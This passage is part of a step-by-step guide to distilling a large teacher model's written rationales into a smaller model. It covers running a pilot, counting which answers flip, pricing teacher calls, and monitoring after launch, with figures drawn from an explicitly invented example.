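3. **Run a pilot on about 300 questions from the first set.** Have the teacher write rationales without seeing the answers. Record their length, their cost and the share that are usable, and count the questions that only the teacher gets right. In the invented example that would be about 39 of the 300, give or take 6. If there are almost none, the teacher's answers have little to add, although its facts might still help. The pilot costs 300 calls and no further training.

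4. **Choose where the rationale goes.** If the task needs intermediate results, try training the model to write the rationale before the answer. Otherwise, start with rationales in separate training examples, with their own loss. Put rationales in the input only if the team can afford teacher calls for every live question. PINTO's design multiplies that cost by the number of options, so a QASC question takes eight rationales.

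5. **Buy training rationales in batches.** Track the number of usable rationales as well as the share, and stop when another batch no longer raises validation accuracy. If a scoring method selects the rationales, compare its choice with a random selection of the same size.

6. **Count the flips.** Use several runs per condition and the seed control, then work out the break-even ratio from the counts. A trained filter needs many flips to learn from. In the invented example, 1,000 questions supply 150, and nearly half of those may be noise. Try a simple rule first.

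7. **Put a price on the gain.** With rationales in the input, a call is worth its cost if

   cost per call < net effect × value of one more right answer

If a right answer is worth $1, the invented example justifies spending up to 3 cents per question without a filter and 4.2 cents with the 82.2% filter. The filter has to read the rationale, so it can't reduce the number of teacher calls, but a rule that uses only the label-only model's confidence can. If the 300 questions with the lowest confidence contained 70 of the beneficial flips and 40 of the harmful ones, calling the teacher on only those would still give a net gain of 30 right answers, with 300 calls instead of 1,000. If a newly wrong answer does more harm than a newly right one does good, harmful flips should have more weight in the calculation.

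8. **Test once on the untouched set.** Compare the label-only model, the unfiltered system and the filtered one. Include a vote of several label-only models, since the filtered system also runs more than one model and voting is another way to spend that compute.

9. **Keep counting after launch.** Run the label-only model alongside the system on a random sample of live questions, and have people label the ones where the two disagree. Repeat the flip count whenever the teacher's provider changes the model or the team retrains the small one, because the old filter learned from the mistakes of a pair of models that no longer exists.
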